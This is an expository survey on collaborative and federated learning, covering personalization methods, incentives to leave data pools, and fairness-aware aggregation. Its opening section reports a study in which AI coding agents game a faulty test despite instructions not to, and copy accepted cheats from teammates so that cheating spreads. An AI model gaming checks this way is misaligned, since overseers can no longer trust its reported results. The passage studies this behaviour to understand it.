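An experiment can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's prior inclination by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and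 told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and the record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of this difference could be because cheating was easier on some problems. But when Vaid planted the records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

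Imitation wasn't the only cause of cheating, since 44% of the agents that saw no example still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they had read this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they hadn't.

A teammate's cheat seems to give other agents both permission to cheat and a method. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the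 record gave the cheat no label, and 82% when it marked the cheat as "accepted".

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

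### Imitation without a change in parameters

Vaid's agents had fixed parameters, so an accepted cheat could affect them only through the text in front of them, and the effect faded when that text was gone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

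In RLCCF and prediction consensus, by contrast, other agents' answers change the agent's parameters. A mistake learned this way stays with the agent in every later task, even if someone deletes the answers it came from, and correcting it takes further training. Imitation should be easier to undo, because a new conversation starts from the same model as before. But every new agent can read the same cheat in a shared store, so the behaviour can persist even though no model has learned it. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading, or whether accepted cheats that end up in training data would make the behaviour permanent.

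## How can each agent take only the help that suits it?

A hospital that knew how far its patients differed from everyone else's could calculate the best weight for the others' estimate. In practice, it has to estimate that distance from its own few patients. Suppose it subtracts the pooled mean of all $K$ hospitals from its own mean. The noise in this difference has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

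which is exactly the threshold that $b^2$ must stay below for pooling to help. The standard error of the measured distance therefore equals the break-even distance at any sample size. With ten hospitals and 20 patients each, both are 2.1 g/L. A hospital that measures a distance of 2 g/L may really be at 0 or at 4, so it can't tell whether to pool.

Several methods let each agent keep its own model and use the group only to reduce noise or provide a good starting point.

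### Using the group's data without moving the target

*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) presents AffPCL, a method that uses the group's data to make an agent's updates less noisy without changing the solution they lead to.

Suppose men have a haemoglobin level of 150 g/L and women 130 at the average hospital. At one hospital both values are 2 g/L higher, and half the patients everywhere are men. This hospital's true mean is 142, but any single patient shows 152 or 132. The hospital can subtract what the same kind of patient would have at the average hospital, then add the pooled mean of 140:

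$$152 - 150 + 140 = 142, \qquad 132 - 130 + 140 = 142.$$

Every patient's data now gives the right answer, even though the hospital differs from the others. In practice, some noise remains because the pooled mean also comes from a sample, but the noise shrinks as more hospitals join.

In general, let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s parameters and $x_0$ the average of all agents' parameters. The update is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha\left[\, g_i(x_i) + g_0(x_0) - g_{0\to i}(x_0) \,\right].$$

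Here $g_i$ is the direction agent $i$ computes from its latest case, and $g_0$ is the average of all agents' directions. The term $g_{0\to i}$ is the direction the average agent would have computed from agent $i$'s case. If all agents see the same mix of cases, $g_0$ and $g_{0\to i}$ cancel on average, so the agent still moves toward its own solution. If the agents are similar, $g_i$ and $g_{0\to i}$ also nearly cancel in each case, which leaves the group's low-noise direction $g_0$. The agents can estimate the average agent's labels together during training, so they don't need to know them in advance.

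Zhang and Azizan analyse problems in which each agent solves its own system of linear equations from noisy samples. Linear regression is one example, and estimating the value of a fixed policy is another. After $T$ samples per agent, every agent's expected squared error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{T}\max\left\{\frac{1}{K},\, \delta\right\},$$

without logarithmic factors and constants of the problem. The heterogeneity $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical agents to 1 for completely different ones, and it covers differences both in the cases that agents see and in their labels. With 20 agents, each needs about a twentieth of the samples if $\delta$ is at most 0.05, about 30% if $\delta$ is 0.3, and 80% if it is 0.8. At $\delta = 0.05$, a twenty-first agent would add nothing to the guarantee.

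Zhang and Azizan's claim that AffPCL never does worse than learning alone holds for the rate but not for the constant factor. Suppose one hospital's values are 130 g/L for men and 150 g/L for women, the reverse of the average hospital's. The corrected values are then 120 and 160. They still average 140, but each is 20 g/L from the mean instead of 10, so the squared error is four times what it would be without help.

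The correction also removes only the noise that comes from which cases an agent happens to see. If men at a hospital vary by 10 g/L for unrecorded reasons, subtracting 150 leaves that variation in place, and the hospital has to average it out with its own patients. The theory excludes such variation by assuming that the recorded case determines the label exactly. Even and colleagues simulated agents that estimate the probability of an event. All the noise in that problem comes from unrecorded causes, and partners became less useful as the target got stricter.

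Hospitals with different patient mixes need a further step. If 70% of a hospital's patients are men but only 50% of the pool's are, the server gives men in the pool a weight of 1.4 and women 0.6 before it calculates that hospital's group direction. These weights can't exceed $K$, since the hospital's own patients are part of the pool. But the server has to know them, and estimating them is hard. Zhang and Azizan proved that for some problems every estimator of such a ratio has a squared error of at least

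$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{96\,T},\, \delta_{\text{env}}^2\right\},$$

where $\delta_{\text{env}}$ is the largest difference between two agents' mixes of cases. The number of agents doesn't appear in this limit, so a larger group would not help.

An agent's gain depends on its distance from the average agent, so an agent can gain a lot even if no other agent is similar to it. For example, a hospital with a mean of 140 gains from a group in which half the hospitals have a mean of 120 and half have a mean of 160, because the group's average is also 140.

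In simulations with 20 agents, AffPCL had lower error than local training, federated averaging and several personalized methods at all four levels of heterogeneity that Zhang and Azizan tried. It also did best with ten simulated users who classified handwritten characters by different criteria, though that test compared it only with local training and federated averaging. AffPCL still did best in a reinforcement learning test with ten agents, where the server estimated the weights from how often agents visited each state.

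### Mixing updates without knowing the differences

PF-LSA, from Labbi, Mangold and Moulines (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA*, needs no such weights. LSA stands for linear stochastic approximation, the same kind of noisy linear problem. Each agent mixes its own update direction with the average of everyone's:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\left[\, \beta\, g_i(x_i) + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j(x_j) \,\right]$$

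This looks like federated averaging, but each agent computes its direction at its own parameters instead of at a shared model, which changes where the agents end up. Suppose the parameters have stopped moving, apart from noise. Averaging the update over all agents shows that the mean direction must be zero. Each agent's update then reduces to $\beta g_i(x_i) = 0$, so each agent has reached its own solution for any nonzero $\beta$, however small.

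The speed depends on two parts of the error. The consensus error is the average of all agents' errors, and the disagreement error is the difference between each agent's error and that average. Suppose ten hospitals, five with a true mean of 138 and five with 142, all start from an estimate of 100. Their errors are −38 and −42, so the consensus error is −40 and the disagreement errors are +2 and −2. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and ignoring noise, each step halves the consensus error but removes only 5% of the disagreement. After ten steps, the consensus error has shrunk to 0.04 in size but the disagreement is still 1.2, so the estimates are about 139.2 and 140.8. The hospitals pull each other's estimates towards 140 for a while, but this bias then fades.

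Labbi and colleagues recommend $\beta = 1/K$. The remaining noise is then proportional to $2\eta/K$, so agents can take steps $K/2$ times as long as they could alone with the same remaining noise. The consensus error therefore shrinks $K/2$ times faster, but the disagreement shrinks at a rate of $\eta\beta$, which is no faster than working alone.

The guaranteed linear speedup therefore requires the disagreement to be negligible from the start. Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the agents' solutions and their mean, $E$ the initial squared consensus error and $\varepsilon$ the target for the average squared error. If the agents' equations differ only in their right-hand sides, as they do for averages, the condition is roughly

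$$D \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{E}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/K}.$$

The ten hospitals have $E = 1{,}600$ and $D = 4$. For the proven speedup to apply at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $D would have to be below 0.6. One shared estimate for all ten hospitals would then have an average squared error of at most 0.6 plus noise, which is already close to the target. The proven speedup is therefore limited to agents that hardly need personal models. For other agents, the bound depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the bound for learning alone.

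The guarantee covers the average error over all agents, so one agent could still do much worse than the rest. It also assumes independent samples, whereas an agent that acts usually sees a chain of related states. Agents can set $\beta$ without knowing how different they are, but the step size in the bound for very different agents depends on that difference.

PF-LSA performed better in simulation than the theory guarantees. Ten agents each estimated the value of a random policy in their own small environment. PF-LSA reached a low error in fewer iterations than standalone agents at every level of heterogeneity tested. However, the standalone agents used a fixed step size one fifth as large, and they might have closed part of the gap by starting with larger steps and shrinking them later.

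### Sharing part of a model

Another approach is to split the model into a part that all agents share and a small part that each agent keeps. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation*, apply this to agents that follow the same policy in different environments and want to know the value of each state. Agent $k$ estimates the value of state $s$ as

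$$\hat V_k(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} B\, \omega_k.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ holds $d$ known features, the shared matrix $B$ combines them into $r$ patterns, and $\omega_k$ holds the agent's own weights for those patterns. With $d = 100$ and $r = 3$, a standalone agent has to learn 100 weights, while an agent with a good $B$ has to learn only three. All the agents help to learn $B$.

After every $L$ actions, an agent compares the rewards it got with those its estimate predicted and uses the error to update both $\omega_k$ and its copy of $B$. A server averages the copies of $B$ and adjusts the result to keep the patterns perpendicular and of length 1, while each $\omega_k$ stays with its agent.

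The method assumes that the same $r$ patterns can describe every agent's true values exactly. If an agent's values don't fit these patterns, its estimates will keep some error no matter how much data it collects. A larger $r$ makes a poor fit less likely but gives each agent more to learn.

If the assumption holds and the agents' weights cover all the patterns, the squared error is on the order of $1/\sqrt{TLK}$ after enough rounds $T$, which is a linear speedup. The proof needs many agents and sets $L = K$. The bound falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the bounds for AffPCL and PF-LSA fall as $1/T$, so it gives a weak guarantee for long runs.

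Wang and colleagues tested the approach on agents that also learn their policies. They found that one policy could do well everywhere in the environments from earlier studies, which made those studies a weak test of personalization, so they built environments in which no single policy could work. Six agents had to balance a pole on a cart, and for half of them every action had the opposite effect. The agents shared the lower layers of a neural network and kept their own output layers. Most ended with higher rewards than standalone agents or agents with one common policy, although they learned slightly more slowly than standalone agents at first.

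### Sharing a starting point

Agents can also train a common starting point that each then adapts with a little data of its own. This is a form of meta-learning. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, look for the parameters $\theta$ that work best after one local training step:

$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big)$$

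$J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, and $\alpha$ is the length of the local step. At $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary federated training of one policy and has the same heterogeneity bias.

The model with the lowest average loss usually isn't the best starting point for local training. For the two agents with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}(w-1)^2$, the average loss is lowest at 0.75. From there, one local gradient step with step size 0.2 takes them to 0.60 and 0.90, with an average loss of 0.098. If they start from 0.43 instead, they reach 0.34 and 0.77, and the average loss is 0.069. The second agent's loss is steeper, so one step takes it a larger fraction of the way to its optimum, and it can start further away.

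To find the best start, an agent has to work out how its local step would change if the start moved:

$$\nabla F_i(\theta) = \big(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big)$$

Estimating the curvature $\nabla^2 J_i$ takes a lot of data. When small neural networks learned to navigate, training failed if the agents used 200 or fewer trajectories (records of complete attempts) per curvature estimate. With 1,000, six of ten runs succeeded. Leaving the curvature out made training reliable, but Beikmohammadi and colleagues proved that this simplified version can settle at a point that is off by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. On a small grid where they could calculate everything exactly, the full method scored 0.79 after adaptation, the simplified one 0.73 and ordinary federated training 0.68.

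The method was most useful for agents that had not taken part in training. Three new agents reached their goals in 75% of attempts when they used the simplified method's starting point without any adaptation. Starting from scratch, they needed about 2,000 trajectories each to do as well. One local step based on 200 trajectories raised the success rate to as much as 86%, but a step based on 20 was too noisy to help.

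Training the starting point used 90,000 trajectories. If it saves each newcomer 2,000, it takes 45 newcomers to save as many trajectories as the training used, not counting what the six original agents gained. The new goals lay on the same arc as the training goals, so the test didn't measure how well the starting point works for very different newcomers.

The advantage of a good start fades as an agent gathers data. Zhang and Azizan point out that the starting error disappears faster than the noise from the agent's own samples, so fine-tuning a shared model hardly changes how fast the agent learns in the long run.

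### Accepting samples until the differences show

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a noisy reward, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. *Adaptive Sample Sharing for Multi Agent Linear Bandits* (Cherkaoui, Barlier and Colin, 2025) gives the example of wireless antennas that learn which settings serve nearby users best. Antennas in similar places can learn from each other's trials, at least early on.

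Each option has a feature vector $x$, and its average reward for agent $i$ is $x^\top\theta_i$ with unknown weights $\theta_i$. To measure distances between weights, Cherkaoui and colleagues use

$$\|v\|_{A_t} = \sqrt{v^\top A_t v}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s x_s^\top,$$

which counts differences more heavily in directions that the agents have tried often. A good agent mostly tries options with high rewards, so these are also the directions that matter.

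Suppose two agents have tried the same $t$ options. With high probability, each agent's own estimate is within some distance $u_t$ of its true weights. Merging the samples reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ but moves the estimate halfway towards the other agent, so the limit becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_{A_t} + \frac{u_t}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is smaller than $u_t$ as long as

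$$\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_{A_t} \le (2-\sqrt{2})\,u_t \approx 0.59\,u_t.$$

An agent should therefore accept another's samples while the difference between them is less than about 59% of its own uncertainty. With a single feature that always equals 1, the left side is $\sqrt{t}$ times the difference in weights. If $u_t$ stays near 3, agents whose weights differ by 0.5 should stop sharing after 12 trials, and agents whose weights differ by 0.1 after about 309. $u_t$ actually grows slowly, but if the weights differ at all, the left side eventually outgrows it.

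The agents don't know how much they truly differ, so their algorithm, BASS, uses an estimate of the difference. Noise can then separate agents that are alike or keep different ones together. Keeping different agents together does limited harm early on, when an agent's own estimate is poor anyway. BASS also relies on a central controller that sees every agent's observations, which many hospitals would find unacceptable.

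### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffPCL | How common each kind of case is for each agent | Contact with a server after every sample | Noise that the recorded features don't explain |
| PF-LSA | A suitable step size | Contact with a server after every sample | Little proven gain unless agents are nearly identical |
| Shared patterns, own weights | Patterns that fit every agent | Frequent averaging of the shared part | Agents that don't fit the patterns |
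| Common starting point | Related tasks | Long joint training | Too few local samples for a useful step |
| BASS | A reliable limit on one's own uncertainty | Central access to all observations | Noisy estimates of the differences |

A common starting point seems best for an agent that has little data and joins a group late. AffPCL has the strongest guarantee for agents that train together, but only where the features explain most of the variation. None of these methods can distinguish a real difference from a local fault, and with AffPCL or PF-LSA the hospital with the faulty analyser might even reach its wrong answer sooner than it would alone. Trust weights on peers' labels carry the opposite risk, because a majority can outvote the one agent that is right.

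### Why agents with good data may leave

A method that helps every agent is of little use if the agents with the best data don't join. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) compares this risk to the used-car market. Buyers who can't judge a car's quality offer an average price, which drives away the owners of good cars. The average quality then drops, so buyers offer less and more owners leave.

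In this model, all agents want to predict the same population, but agent $j$'s data have a bias $\theta_j$. Collecting data is costly. An organiser trains one predictor on the combined data. The predictor's bias $\bar\theta$ is the average of the contributors' biases, weighted by how much data each supplies. If the organiser knows every $\theta_j$, the best plan is to give everyone the predictor but request data only from the agents with the lowest bias, asking each for about the most it would supply before preferring to work alone.

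This plan fails if agents report their own quality. An agent that reports better data has to supply less, so every contributor claims the best possible quality. The organiser then sets requests that would leave each agent indifferent between joining and leaving if the pool were as good as claimed. The pool is worse than claimed, so agent $j$'s actual gain from joining is proportional to $\theta_j - \bar\theta$, and joining benefits only agents whose data is worse than the pool's average.

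Suppose three agents have biases of 1, 2 and 3 and supply equal amounts of data. The average bias is 2, so the first agent leaves. The average then rises to 2.5, so the second leaves too. Capitaine and colleagues proved that in every stable outcome the pool is either empty or contains only the agent with the worst data.

The collapse is so complete because the organiser leaves contributors no surplus. If it requested less data, good agents could benefit despite some bad data, but they would still have a reason to exaggerate their quality.

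Payments could give agents a reason to report honestly, but some agents would have to receive money, which Capitaine and colleagues rule out. Instead, they have the organiser measure the quality of each agent's data. Each agent first supplies a small sample, which the organiser compares with a small trusted sample from the target population. For yes-or-no labels, the organiser flips the agent's labels, adds the trusted sample and trains a classifier on the mixture. If the agent's data are good, the flipped labels contradict the trusted ones and no classifier can fit both well. A classifier that does fit both well therefore shows that the agent's data differ from the target.

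The organiser then uses these estimates to set its requests. When it calculates an agent's share, it treats that agent's data as slightly better than measured and everyone else's as slightly worse, to avoid asking for too much. With high probability, no agent then gains by leaving on its own. A group of agents might still gain by leaving together, and the proof assumes that all agents value accuracy equally relative to the cost of data. The method also requires the trusted sample, the same kind of outside evidence that would expose a faulty analyser.

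### Who gets the gains

Agents can also disagree about what is fair. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, return to their model of agents that estimate averages and consider two standards. The egalitarian standard is that all agents should have similar errors, which makes sense if a hospital has little data because it is poor. The proportional standard is that an agent with five times as much data should have a fifth of the error, which rewards hospitals that put effort into collecting it.

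The table applies their formulas to two agents with 5 and 25 samples, $s^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Arrangement | Error with 5 samples | Error with 25 samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| One shared estimate | 1.72 | 0.39 | 4.4 |
| Own estimate with the best weights | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |

Working alone gives exactly proportional errors. With the best weights, the small agent's error falls by 45% and the large agent's by 9%. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that a small agent with optimal weights never has more than its proportional error, but never has less error than a larger partner. If the largest agent has at most $c \cdot s^2/\sigma^2$ samples, no agent's error is more than $2c + 1$ times another's. In the example $c$ is 2.5, so the limit is 6. The same limit holds for a single shared estimate.

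If a shared estimate leaves a small agent with more than its proportional error, at least one agent would do better alone. In one example, agents with 50 and 100 samples have errors of 0.96 and 0.29 with the shared estimate, a ratio of 3.3 instead of the proportional 2. Both would leave, because their errors alone would be 0.2 and 0.1.

Personal estimates with the best weights remove this reason to leave, but they don't solve the problem of cost. Data are free in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, but if joining costs money, a 9% improvement may not persuade a large hospital to join.

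## Can the way updates are combined limit the spread of bias?

Some federations need a single shared model, such as a bank that must apply the same rule in every branch, so they can't give each agent its own. The server can still change how much each agent's update counts or what the agents train for. Federated averaging weights agents by their number of records, so a large agent with biased data strongly influences everyone's model. Most alternatives measure fairness first, and it matters whether they measure it at each agent or over all agents together.

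### Fair at every agent, unfair overall

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college with two departments, each of which is an agent.

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 26% | 74% |

Neither department treats men and women differently, but the overall gap is 48 percentage points because most women apply to the department that rejects most applicants. Sites can also treat men and women differently without producing an overall gap. Suppose two equally large sites each have as many men as women. If one approves 80% of men and 20% of women, and the other does the reverse, both sexes have an overall approval rate of 50%.

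Fairness at every agent does carry over to the whole if the agents have similar proportions of each group. Let $r_k$ be the number of women per man at agent $k$, and $r$ the same ratio over all agents. Wang and colleagues proved that if no agent has a demographic parity gap above $\varepsilon$, the overall gap is at most

$$\varepsilon + \max_k \left| \frac{r_k}{r} - 1 \right|.$$

For two equally large sites, one with 52% women and the other with 48%, the second term is 0.08. In the college example it is 8, which is too large to guarantee anything because no gap can exceed 1.

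The gap within each agent and the overall gap are both guaranteed to vanish, whatever the agents' sizes, only if the model makes favourable predictions at the same rate for both groups and across all agents. If disease rates differ between hospitals, a model that does this must make mistakes. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) nevertheless tries to reduce both gaps at once, partly by grouping agents with similar fairness before averaging. A patient who always goes to the same hospital is affected mainly by that hospital's gap. The overall gap is better for detecting a model that disadvantages the hospitals where most members of one group go.

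### Favouring agents that match the overall gap

In 2023, Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, in *FairFed*, proposed weights based on how closely an agent's gap matches the overall one. Each agent first corrects its own training data, for example with the reweighting from the census experiments. It also measures the current shared model's gap $D_k$ on its own data. The usual measure is the equal opportunity gap: the difference between groups in how often people with a favourable true label get a favourable prediction. Using secure aggregation, the server works out the gap $D$ over all records without seeing any agent's contribution. The weights $u_k$ start at the agents' shares of the data, and in every round they change according to

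$$u_k \leftarrow u_k - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta\right), \qquad \Delta_k = |D - D_k|,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of all $\Delta_k$. The server then rescales the weights to add up to 1. At $\beta = 0$ this is federated averaging.

Suppose the shared model has gaps of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40 at three equally large agents and 0.25 overall. With $\beta = 1$, the weights become 27%, 42% and 32%, so the agent with the smallest gap gets the least weight. This makes sense if the agents correct their own data. An agent with the same gap as the whole federation will push the model in the direction that reduces the overall gap, while an agent with almost no gap has little to correct.

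Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on US census data with men and women very unevenly spread across the agents. The equal opportunity gap between the sexes was 17.4 percentage points with federated averaging, 5.2 with the best local correction alone, and 1.7 with FairFed and local reweighting. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. When the agents were alike, FairFed did no better than local correction. The reported gaps are averages of signed differences over 20 runs, so a run that favoured women could cancel one that favoured men. The typical gap may therefore have been larger.

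Results on naturally divided data were mixed. With the 50 states and Puerto Rico as agents, the gap between white and non-white people was 6.2 points with federated averaging, 6.6 with local correction and 5.0 with FairFed. In a study of nurses' stress levels, FairFed reduced the gap between the sexes from 19.9 points to 0.4. But a model can easily have a small gap if it does little better than guessing, and FairFed's accuracy there was only 55.6%. Always predicting the more common answer would have scored about 53%.

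### A penalty on the overall gap

FedGFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and adds the overall gap to the training goal. No agent can calculate this gap from its own data, but it is the size of a sum to which each agent contributes one number. Let $p_k$ be the fraction of agent $k$'s cases that are women with a favourable prediction, $q_k$ the same fraction for men, and $b$ and $d$ the overall shares of women and men. Then

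$$D = \left| \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, G_k \right|, \qquad G_k = \frac{p_k}{b} - \frac{q_k}{d}.$$

In the college example, department A contributes $0.18/0.5 - 0.02/0.5 = 0.32$ and department B contributes $0.08/0.5 - 0.72/0.5 = -1.28$. The departments have equal shares of the data, so the overall gap is the average of the two, −0.48, or 48 points in favour of men. An agent with only one group, such as a women's clinic, can also compute its contribution, even though its local gap is undefined.

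The server reports only whether the sum favours women ($\sigma = +1$) or men ($\sigma = -1$). If the penalty is proportional to the gap, each agent then minimises

$$F_k(w) + \rho\,\sigma\, G_k(w),$$

where $F_k$ is its usual loss and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agents average after every step, they follow the gradient of the penalised common goal. In the college, however, both departments would have a reason to admit more women or fewer men, although each had treated the sexes equally. Closing the overall gap can therefore open gaps at individual agents.

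Wang and colleagues tested ten agents that predicted incomes and compared the demographic parity gap between white and non-white people. When the agents were very different, the gap was 2.9 points for federated averaging, 2.0 for local reweighting, 1.6 for FairFed and 0.8 for FedGFT. In this test, FedGFT was as accurate as federated averaging. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, FedGFT reduced the gap between the sexes from 14.7 to 8.1 points, but accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%.

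The comparison may be unfair to FairFed. On the photographs, FairFed's equal opportunity gap was about as large as federated averaging's, while local reweighting nearly closed the gap. This suggests that FairFed ran without the local corrections it depends on. The tests also measured only the overall gap, so the gaps at individual agents may have grown.

### BAMA and a shorter step

Bias-Aware Model Aggregation, or BAMA, is the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose for language models trained partly on stereotypes. The server tests each agent's model on part of CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, a similar test in which the model chooses between stereotyped and other words. The bias score $b_i$ is proportional to the sum of the two deviations from 50%, and the weights are

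$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda b_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda b_j}}.$$

For scores of 10, 10 and 30 and $\lambda = 0.05$, the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The most biased agent has a little over a third as much influence as each of the others.

For federated averaging, the paper prints the update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i w_i\, \frac{n_i}{n}\,(\theta_i - \theta_t).$$

The weights $w_i$ and the data shares $n_i/n$ each add up to 1, but their products don't. With three agents that have equal amounts of data, the products are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to a third. The shared model therefore moves only a third as far in each round as it would with a proper weighted average. Dividing by the sum of the products would fix this.

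A shorter step could make a model look less biased just by keeping it closer to the original model. The table tests this with the published scores for one biased and two clean agents. Each cell gives the deviations on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the fourth column shows what they would be if the model had changed only a third as much as it did under federated averaging.

| Model | Original | Federated averaging | A third of the change | BAMA |
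|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 / 17.79 | 21.06 / 19.14 | 20.17 / 18.24 | 20.01 / 17.96 |
| Mistral | 18.91 / 14.94 | 19.79 / 17.34 | 19.20 / 15.74 | 18.72 / 16.18 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 / 12.29 | 18.82 / 13.68 | 17.63 / 12.75 | 16.32 / 12.05 |
| Gemma 2 | 15.46 / 17.66 | 17.52 / 20.23 | 16.15 / 18.52 | 15.14 / 18.82 |

BAMA lowered the deviations by 1.5 points on average, and the shorter step could account for about three quarters of that. That share is probably an overestimate, because scores need not change in proportion to parameters and the shortfall from shorter steps shrinks over several rounds. For example, if local training takes each agent halfway to a common goal in every round, five full rounds cover 97% of the distance and five shortened rounds cover 60%.

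Other results suggest that the weights do more than shorten the step. In half of the eight comparisons, BAMA ended with a lower deviation than the original model, which a shorter step in the same direction wouldn't explain. BAMA's version for FedAdam doesn't multiply by the data shares, and FedAdam also rescales its steps, so a uniform shrinkage would largely cancel out. BAMA's average improvement with FedAdam was again 1.5 points.

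The experiments may also have used a different formula from the printed one, which could be checked in the code the paper links to. A run with ordinary weights and a third of the usual step would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the shorter step, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report how well the models learned to follow instructions, and they would presumably learn this less well with a shorter step.

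### The only agent with minority patients

A more general objection is that discounting unusual updates may remove the only agent that represents a minority. Suppose ten hospitals have equally many patients, and half of the patients at the tenth belong to a minority that the other nine never see. The shared model correctly diagnoses 90% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients, whether they are ill or healthy. The tenth hospital reports a gap of 0.3 between the two groups because the model has learned too little about minority patients. Reducing this hospital's weight in response would give the model even less information about the minority.

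Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to FairFed in *Fairis*. First, FairFed's weights have no lower limit and can become negative, in which case the usual implementation sets them to zero and the excluded agent's patients or customers no longer contribute to the shared model. Second, FairFed can give a fairer agent less weight than a more biased one, as in the example with three agents above.

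Their own rule, Fairis, uses the size of an agent's gap instead of its distance from the overall gap:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - D_k}{\sum_j (\eta - D_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

Since no gap exceeds 1, every weight is positive. An agent's weight falls as its gap grows, if the other agents' gaps stay the same. With $\eta = 1.01$, agents with gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 get weights of 9%, 44% and 47%. The server also shortens any update longer than a limit $C$, so agent $k$ can move the shared model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round. Without this limit, an agent could make up for a small weight by sending a larger update.

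These guarantees require agents to report their gaps honestly, and they do not cover the overall gap. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, every agent has a gap of zero, and therefore an equal weight, but the gap over all agents is 0.98.

A positive weight can also be too small to matter. At $\eta = 1.01$, an agent with the largest possible gap gets about 1% of the weight of a perfectly fair agent. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a weight of 0.5% contributes little in any round and claim only that it is never permanently excluded.

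In the example of the ten hospitals, Fairis does worse than FairFed, the rule it criticises. If hospitals without minority patients count as having no gap, Fairis lowers the tenth hospital's weight from 10% to 7.2%. Under FairFed, the tenth hospital's gap matches the overall gap, because all the minority patients are there. For hospitals where the gap is undefined, FairFed instead uses the difference between their accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is 0.015 here, so the tenth hospital's weight rises to 11.4% after one round with $\beta = 1$. But Fairis measures the gap after local training, which may already have improved the hospital's model for its minority patients.

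Trivedi and colleagues tested the rules on three sets of financial records. They used three agents, one of which deliberately trained a biased model. The table shows that agent's weight, followed by the average equal opportunity gap of the other two agents' models.

| Rule | German credit | Taiwanese credit cards | US incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 39.5%, 0.378 | 21.0%, 0.485 | 30.3%, 0.519 |
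| Equal weights | 33.3%, 0.420 | 33.3%, 0.542 | 33.3%, 0.479 |
| FairFed | 38.0%, 0.356 | 0.0%, 0.466 | 18.0%, 0.499 |
| Fairis | 0.5%, 0.386 | 4.8%, 0.409 | 18.3%, 0.510 |

Fairis greatly reduced the biased agent's weight on the first two datasets, but the other agents' models became clearly fairer only on the Taiwanese data. On the German data, their gap was no smaller than with federated averaging, even though the biased agent had almost no weight. (The paper's text gives different figures for this case, 0.364 for Fairis and 0.390 for federated averaging.) There were only three runs and the results varied widely between them, so small differences could be due to chance.

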